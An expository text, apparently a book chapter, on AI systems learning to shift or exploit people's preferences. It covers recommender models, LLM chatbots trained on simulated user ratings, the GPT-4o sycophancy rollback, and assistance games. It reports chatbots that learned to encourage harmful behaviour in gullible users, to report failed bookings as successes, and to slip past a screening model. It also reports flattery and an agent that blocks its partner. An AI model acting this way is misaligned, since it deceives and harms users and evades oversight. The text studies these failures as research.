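Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to make this explicit. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does. The transition function becomes

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

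so the AI's action $a_t$ can affect the person's next cognitive state as well as the rest of the world. A recommender that maximizes total clicks is then maximizing the expected value of

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

in which each term uses the preferences the person has at that moment.

They define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. The incentive depends on which policies earn the most reward and doesn't require any intention to manipulate. The learner doesn't need to represent preferences either, because it can discover by trial and error that some sequences of actions bring more reward.

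The repairs that help an agent deal with responsive partners can also let it discover this incentive. Adding a tit-for-tat player's memory to the state lets the agent learn that cooperation increases its reward, but adding a person's changing tastes lets it learn that shifting those tastes does too. An agent that wrongly assumes people never change has a worse model but no reason to plan such a shift, although it may still cause one by accident.

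### Shifting a taste and then serving it

Suppose a recommender shows a person two videos, one after the other, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The person initially clicks on a science video with probability 0.5 and on a conspiracy video with probability 0.2. Being shown one conspiracy video permanently changes the person's taste, so the probabilities become 0.1 for science and 0.9 for conspiracy.

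Two science videos earn 1.0 on average, and two conspiracy videos earn $0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$. The recommender gains 0.1 by first shifting the person's taste and then serving the new taste. By the person's original taste, the two conspiracy videos are worth only 0.4.

A short-sighted learner, which maximizes only the next click, shows science videos because 0.5 is more than 0.2. A far-sighted learner that counts both clicks equally shows conspiracy videos. With a discount factor $\gamma$, conspiracy videos win when $0.2 + 0.9\gamma$ exceeds $0.5 + 0.5\gamma$, which happens when $\gamma$ is above 0.75. The threshold drops if more videos follow, because conspiracy videos get fewer expected clicks than science videos only on the first video. Over ten videos, conspiracy videos get 8.3 expected clicks and science videos get 5.0. If the videos never end, conspiracy videos win for any $\gamma$ above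 about 0.43.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person whose preferences can change once and never back. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without the change, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon makes the change. Here the averages are 0.9 after the change and 0.5 without it.

Making the learner short-sighted removes this incentive but can create others. Suppose a clickbait headline gets a click with probability 0.7 but disappoints the person, who then clicks on anything with probability only 0.2. The short-sighted learner shows the headline and averages 0.9 clicks over two steps, while the far-sighted learner avoids it and averages 1.0. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A designer who lengthens the horizon to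 get rid of clickbait may therefore give the recommender a reason to shift people's tastes.

A short-sighted recommender can also shift tastes without planning to. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved nearly all users' tastes toward the same point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. When the recommendations were random, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The rule for how tastes changed came from earlier research, so the simulation shows what a recommender would do to people who follow that rule. Carroll and colleagues also note that nobody had yet measured how much of this harmful influence occurs in practice.

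Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, recounts that Evans and Kasirzadeh got a similar result with plain Q-learning. Their simulated users became more polarized when they saw opposing political views, and the recommender learned to exploit this. Q-learning has no model of the user, so leaving people's preferences out of an algorithm does not prevent it from influencing them.

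Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the recommender's reward. The penalty is how engaging the person finds the chosen items after the recommender has influenced their taste, minus how engaging they would find the same items if their taste had developed in some "safe" way. If we take the original taste as safe, the two conspiracy videos have a penalty of $1.1 - 0.4 = 0.7$ and the science videos have none. Subtracting even a fifth of the penalty makes the science videos the better choice. The method requires a good prediction of how tastes will change, and it penalizes changes the person would have welcomed.

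### Language models trained on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots would learn to exploit the people who rate them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings from the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones.

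There were four kinds of task:

| Task | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is drawn to something harmful, such as drug abuse | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | To report success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, which made users likelier to try it |
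| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

Not every user would realistically reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made most users in the therapy task rate sound advice higher. The rest, whom they call gameable, still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions did not say that the gameable users were gullible.

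Such a small group is enough because the user's background is part of the MDP's state, and the best action in one state does not depend on how rare that state is. Suppose a reply earns 1 if the user likes it and −1 if the user dislikes it. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, and tailoring the reply to each kind of user earns 1. The difference is tiny, but the optimal policy still tailors its replies. When a state is rare, the learner just has fewer chances to discover the best action in it.

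To reduce the harmful behavior, the researchers mixed standard safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, but the behavior barely declined. They also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. Screening often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting success, but the chatbot learned instead to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, a subtler behavior that was harder for the screening model to recognize.

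Ordinary tests did not reliably detect the problem. Scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often stayed the same after training, and in the therapy task with 2 percent gameable users, they were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful behavior. When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

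Experiments with simulated users cannot measure how many real people would reward such replies, or how the replies would affect them. A real customer eventually finds out there is no ticket and may stop using the service. In the advice task, simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that the exact number of gameable people matters little if a chatbot can learn to target even a small minority. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and coauthors in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators.

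The experiments are also better evidence of exploiting people than of changing them. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and in most tasks the chatbot exploited a desire or blind spot the user already had. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, as distinct from deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, which would give a far-sighted learner more opportunity to change someone, but training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

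### Steering a partner in the kitchen

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) provides evidence that a learner can influence real people in the cooking game Overcooked. The agents were trained only on recordings of people playing together, without practicing with a person or a simulator. The agents' reward differed from the standard one, so partners playing the usual way would make poor choices unless the agent steered them.

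In one kitchen, a soup was worth twice as much if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near the person and then go to fetch ingredients. In one recorded game, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. No one in the training data had used this tactic, but some players had put plates down by mistake and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. The algorithm combined the two behaviors.

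A second experiment doubled the reward for soups made only with tomatoes. The agent also learned a compact description $z$ of its partner's current strategy, which it inferred from the last several steps and used to choose its actions. It blocked the partner's way to the onions only while the partner seemed to be heading for them. Agents with this description earned more than agents that only remembered the same steps, and both did much better than agents that saw only the current state. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the methods earned about the same, so the advantage with people probably came from changing their behavior.

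The study had only ten participants and measured changes within a single game. Still, it shows that a better model of a person can make influence more effective. Hong and colleagues call such influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent can coach people toward better strategies or push them toward a wrong goal.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. (Sycophancy here means excessive flattery and agreement by a chatbot.) The problem was clear by April 27, and the next day the company began restoring the previous version.

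The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and says that user ratings can favor more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the effect of the ratings cannot be separated from that of the other changes.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on automated tests, none of which specifically measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company gave more weight to the favorable results. Its user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which resemble the signal the new reward encouraged the model to maximize. Such a trial is unlikely to reveal that users' approval is a poor measure of what is good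 for them.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This is a sensible response to flattery that, like clickbait, people enjoy at first and later resent. It is less reassuring about the other kind of influence, because a chatbot could also raise long-term satisfaction by making people easier to satisfy or more dependent on it.

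### Where flattery comes from and what it does

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, late 2026) casts doubt on the common view that training on human preferences is the main cause of flattery. The study tested three small open models after each stage of training, in which a model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after the imitation stage were at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

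This weakens the case against preference data more than the case against optimizing for users' approval. The three models learned from prepared collections of answers, not from ratings by the people they were talking to, so they could not learn which individual users would reward flattery. The example answers may also have carried some effects of earlier feedback training, since developers sometimes take such answers from existing models.

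Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted how often people in preference datasets chose the more agreeable of two answers and subtracted how often they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. It also varied a lot with who did the rating. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the third dataset slightly favored the less agreeable one. An earlier analysis of the first dataset, cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), found a stronger pattern, with matching the user's views among the best predictors of which answer people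 preferred.

Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The models received no further training, so the increase was not a response to those users' ratings. But a profile provides the same kind of information that the therapy chatbot used to select which users to encourage.

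Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else. In a 2025 version of the study, Cheng and colleagues report that people also saw the flattering AI as higher in quality and more trustworthy.

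Flattery can therefore both change people and earn their approval, which is what a learner would need to benefit from it. But these experiments compared ready-made styles of response, so they don't show that any company's training produced flattery because of how it changes people. A model could learn to flatter simply because users enjoy it.

### Making the person a player

One alternative is to treat the person as a second decision-maker whose goals the AI shares. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a stochastic game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter $\theta$ for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, so the robot has to learn the human's goal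 to do well.

They contrast this with an earlier model of assistance in which the human is part of the environment. Only a human modeled as a player can have a reason to teach the robot. In an example that shows the value of teaching, a human and a robot make paperclips worth $\theta$ each and staples worth $1 - \theta$ each. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

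Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that treats the human as a fixed demonstrator who always makes the most valuable items infers from this only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00 in total, a robot that understands this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 to communicate better, the human raises their combined total by about 4.

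The shared goal also changes how the robot uses feedback. A robot that maximizes ratings gains from any action that produces a thumbs-up. In an assistance game, a thumbs-up is only evidence about $\theta$, and if the robot got it by lying about a booking, it is weak evidence of what the person wants. The robot gets no reward for the lie unless it helps achieve the person's goal.

Assistance games are hard to solve at a useful size. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent problem with hidden information, in which an imaginary coordinator chooses for both players. For a game with 100 states and 10 possible goals, this problem has only 1,000 hidden states, but at every step the coordinator has to pick a rule that gives the human an action for each goal. If the human has five actions, there are 9,765,625 such rules.

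*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers a way to avoid this problem in a version of the game where a human and an assistant interact repeatedly. Its algorithms are efficient and let the two learn separately. In the long run, the pair is guaranteed at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best joint policy would have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. This is a worst-case result, so an assistant might do much better on ordinary tasks. The guarantee assumes that the human and the assistant share a goal.

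### A player can be manipulated too

Calling the person a player does not by itself remove the incentive to change them. Suppose we describe the two-step recommender as a stochastic game in which the person has a separate reward. If the recommender still earns 1 for each click, it still gains by shifting the person's taste. A better model of how the person learns may even make the problem worse. LOLA agents predict how a partner will learn in order to steer that learning, and agents trained against an adaptive partner in the prisoner's dilemma learned to extort it.

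Conversely, a recommender that treats the person as environment has no reason to shift the person's taste if its reward depends on the original taste. In an assistance game, the shared goal makes the difference, so the choice of objective matters at least as much as the choice of model. The model still affects what a designer is likely to notice. An MDP has only the AI's reward function, which a designer can easily fill with whatever signal is available. A game also has a place for the person's own reward, which prompts the designer to ask whether the two rewards are the same.

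Even an AI that shares a person's goal might manipulate them for their own good. If it is confident about $\theta$ and expects the person to choose badly, it can earn more reward by hiding an option or blocking the way, as the cooking agent did with the onions. Honesty and freedom of choice affect the shared reward only if $\theta$ includes them. An AI that is wrong about $\theta$ would steer the person toward the wrong goal.

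Assistance games also assume that $\theta$ never changes. An assistant in the model therefore cannot earn more reward by altering the person's goals, but a real assistant can still alter them, and the model leaves this out.

### Which preferences should count

If an AI can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide which of that person's preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies them to the two-step recommender, assuming the person would keep watching science videos if left alone.

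| Preferences that count | Best choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Conspiracy, 1.1 to 1.0 | Often rewards influence |
| Those held at the end | Conspiracy, 1.8 to 1.0 | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Those held at the start | Science, 1.0 to 0.4 | Can lock in views that the person would outgrow |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Science | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
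| Those held at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Science | May permit very little |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Science | Still favors clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to make that judgment |
| All of them, so that none is worse off than without the AI | Science | May permit only doing nothing |

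Training on human ratings comes closest to using a person's final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. In the example, using final preferences creates the strongest incentive to influence the person, because once their taste has shifted, they approve of both conspiracy videos, including the one they would originally have disliked.

Relying on the person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence, though it seems safer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants most of all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. Initial preferences can also result from earlier influence. If the person in the two-step example had already acquired the taste for conspiracies,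 an AI with this objective would keep serving it.

We can't determine which influence is wrong from the numbers alone. If the conspiracy videos were mathematics lessons that a student finds dull at first and later loves, every value in the example would stay the same, but most people would want the AI to shift the student's taste. A rule against all influence would prohibit tutoring, whose whole purpose is to change people, and therapy, where that is much of the purpose.

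Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that any single objective handles every case well, though they note that people help one another acceptably without one. A designer might ask people in advance which changes they would welcome, so that a student could agree to lessons and refuse propaganda. But the eight objectives use only the preferences a person has, in a given cognitive state, about what the AI does. They can't directly include the student's preferences about moving from one cognitive state to another.
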